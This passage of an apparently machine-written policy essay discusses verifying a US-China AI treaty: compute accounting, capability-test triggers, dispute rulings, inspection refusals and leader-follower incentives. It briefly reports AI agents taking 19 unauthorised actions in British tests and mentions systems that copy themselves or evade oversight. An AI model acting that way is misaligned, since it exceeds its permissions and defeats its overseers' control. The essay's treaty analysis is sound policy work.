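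A joint team arrives and studies two months of records. At the efficiency of Huawei's site at Horinger, cooling of that size would serve about 183,000 H100e, or about 264 million chip-hours over 60 days. B's customer logs account for 60% of those hours. B says the rest went to small experiments and military work, which it refuses to show. The remaining 105 million chip-hours would be enough for a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the team cannot tell whether such a run took place.

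To avoid an argument about the missing hours that could go on for months, the treaty requires B to let the team test the strongest model at the site if the unexplained time is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Testing takes another two months. The model passes 44% of the tasks with B's software and 57% with A's, and the trigger is 50%. B objects that A's software is unrealistic, but the treaty accepts either side's software and counts the higher score. The trigger fires six months after the site crossed 500 megawatts, and the obligations take effect in month nine.

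If the danger begins in month 12, the parties have three months to spare. B could use them up by delaying the meeting, the visit and the tests by a month each. It could also move its best model to another building before the team arrived. The design makes both kinds of evasion easier to notice but cannot prevent them. A would know which step was late and could ask why a site of that size held only a weak model.

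### Who rules on a dispute

In this example, the treaty text settles each argument. No text can cover every dispute, so the parties also need to know who decides the ones it leaves open.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that in arms control, each state has usually judged the other's compliance for itself. This protects sovereignty but resolves few disputes. In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that it considered a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two countries' joint commission for such complaints could only discuss them, and the Soviet Union did not admit the breach until 1989.

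A joint technical body could work faster if its members already knew each other and the equipment. Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, modelled partly on the existing US-China consultations on military safety at sea. This kind of body would be best at measurement questions, such as whether a test ran correctly, but it could deadlock on anything important if each side had equal numbers.

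The rule for a deadlock would then decide most cases. The accused state can always block the trigger if it needs agreement to fire, and the accuser can always set it off if it fires without agreement. A deadlock could instead lead to the next, more intrusive check, so that blocking an answer brings in more evidence. That works until the last tier, where someone has to decide whether the trigger fires.

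A third party could do so, but both countries have rejected outside rulings before. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favor of Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. Both have been more willing to accept outside assessors. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, published reviews of the United States in 2016 and China in 2019, both by teams from other countries and international bodies. Banking rules are far less sensitive than secret AI models, but the example suggests that outsiders could establish the facts while the treaty sets the consequences.

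A state may refuse access no matter who decides. Refusing inspection is itself noncompliance under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, as Panda notes, so nobody has to prove what the state is hiding. In 1993, North Korea refused inspectors entry to two suspected nuclear waste sites and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council within weeks, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council action against themselves.

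Refusing access to inspectors is also uncertain evidence, as Iraq's obstruction showed. Suppose that a state with a dangerous project refuses access 80% of the time and an innocent one refuses 30% of the time to protect other secrets. If the chance that a state has a dangerous project is already 32% after one alarm, a refusal raises it to 56%. That is enough to justify a stronger response than another meeting, but probably not enough to treat guilt as proved.

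A treaty could make both states' obligations begin provisionally when one state refuses inspectors and end as soon as that state admits them. But a state that has just refused inspectors may refuse the new obligations too. The other state could then only suspend its own duties or penalize the refusing state in other areas, such as trade. Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. Panda considers politics, not technology, the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification, and the same is probably true for AI.

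### What the follower fears

A state's view of a trigger depends on whether it expects to be ahead or behind when the trigger fires. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. The United States would therefore have to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. In an earlier Lawfare essay, the two explain that second place might look intolerable because a country could face annihilation in a war against an opponent with complete military dominance through AI.

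Some people in Beijing also distrust the nuclear precedent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American writer recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

China's state press has been harsher about American AI executives' calls to slow down. In September 2026 the Global Times called an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) say that the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't both aim to contain China. Sputnik's reprint of Qi's article, *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), includes telecoms analyst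 Ma Jihua's view that every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going.

The charge has some basis. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that his proposed measures, which included tighter controls on chip exports, would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. But a proposal can serve American interests and still respond to a real danger, and Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

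Some Chinese experts take both the danger and the need for checks seriously. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua University researcher Dong (2026) points to 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in British tests of systems built on American models.

American critics suspect the opposite. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China, which is behind, would gain by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. It also objects that arms control's method of counting and capping does not suit a general-purpose technology. A trigger for consultation avoids much of that objection because it counts without capping. A former State Department arms control expert, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees little willingness in Beijing to make and keep strong AI safety commitments.

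Much of this disagreement is about whom the obligations bind. Suppose the leader will cross a trigger a year before the follower, and the obligation is a cap on new training. If the cap binds both states when the leader crosses, it freezes the follower a year behind, which Salib says China will reject. If it binds each state only when that state crosses, the leader has to wait while the follower catches up, which the American critics fear. The terms could instead let the follower train up to the level where the leader stopped, but the leader would then lose its advantage. Inspections and exchanges of test results don't determine the states' relative positions in this way, so both states should find them easier to accept as the first obligations.

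### Why a leader might give warning

A state that expects to cross the trigger first could also object that it would mostly give warnings rather than receive them, and that each warning would show its rival how far ahead it is. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites Donald Trump's comment that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. *America First*, a Substack post, goes further, arguing that only one country can produce a frontier model and asking whether the United States could pace AI progress without a deal.

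The value of reciprocal warning depends on how sure the leader is of staying ahead. Let *q* be the chance that the rival crosses first, *V* the value of being warned and *C* the cost of giving a warning. The leader gains from the arrangement if

q × V > (1 − q) × C

If a state gains 100 units from being warned and loses 20 from giving a warning, *q* has to exceed one in six. Someone who believes the argument in *America First* would put *q* lower. The article that Sputnik reprinted cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and someone who relied on that figure would put *q* much higher. Neither the argument nor the figure is a safe guide, because the gap depends heavily on which tests people choose.

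The calculation leaves out the dangers that the leader's own models pose to it. Wagman argues that neither country benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight. The leader may therefore want its own trigger to fire if its rival is also bound. She considers restraint rational only if each side is confident that the other is bound.

The United States may also learn from China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the American lead in tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed and that both countries would gain by sharing them, because future advances could come from China. Chinese regulators already run a large system of mandatory registration and testing, so they would bring experience as well as demands to a joint body.

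Using several indicators could make an agreement easier to reach because each indicator reveals more about one country than the other. American companies reveal more through their accounts and incident reports, while Chinese companies reveal more through their published models. The United States could accept a trigger based on the growth of its largest data centres in return for tests of unpublished Chinese models, and China could ask for the same tests of closed American models.
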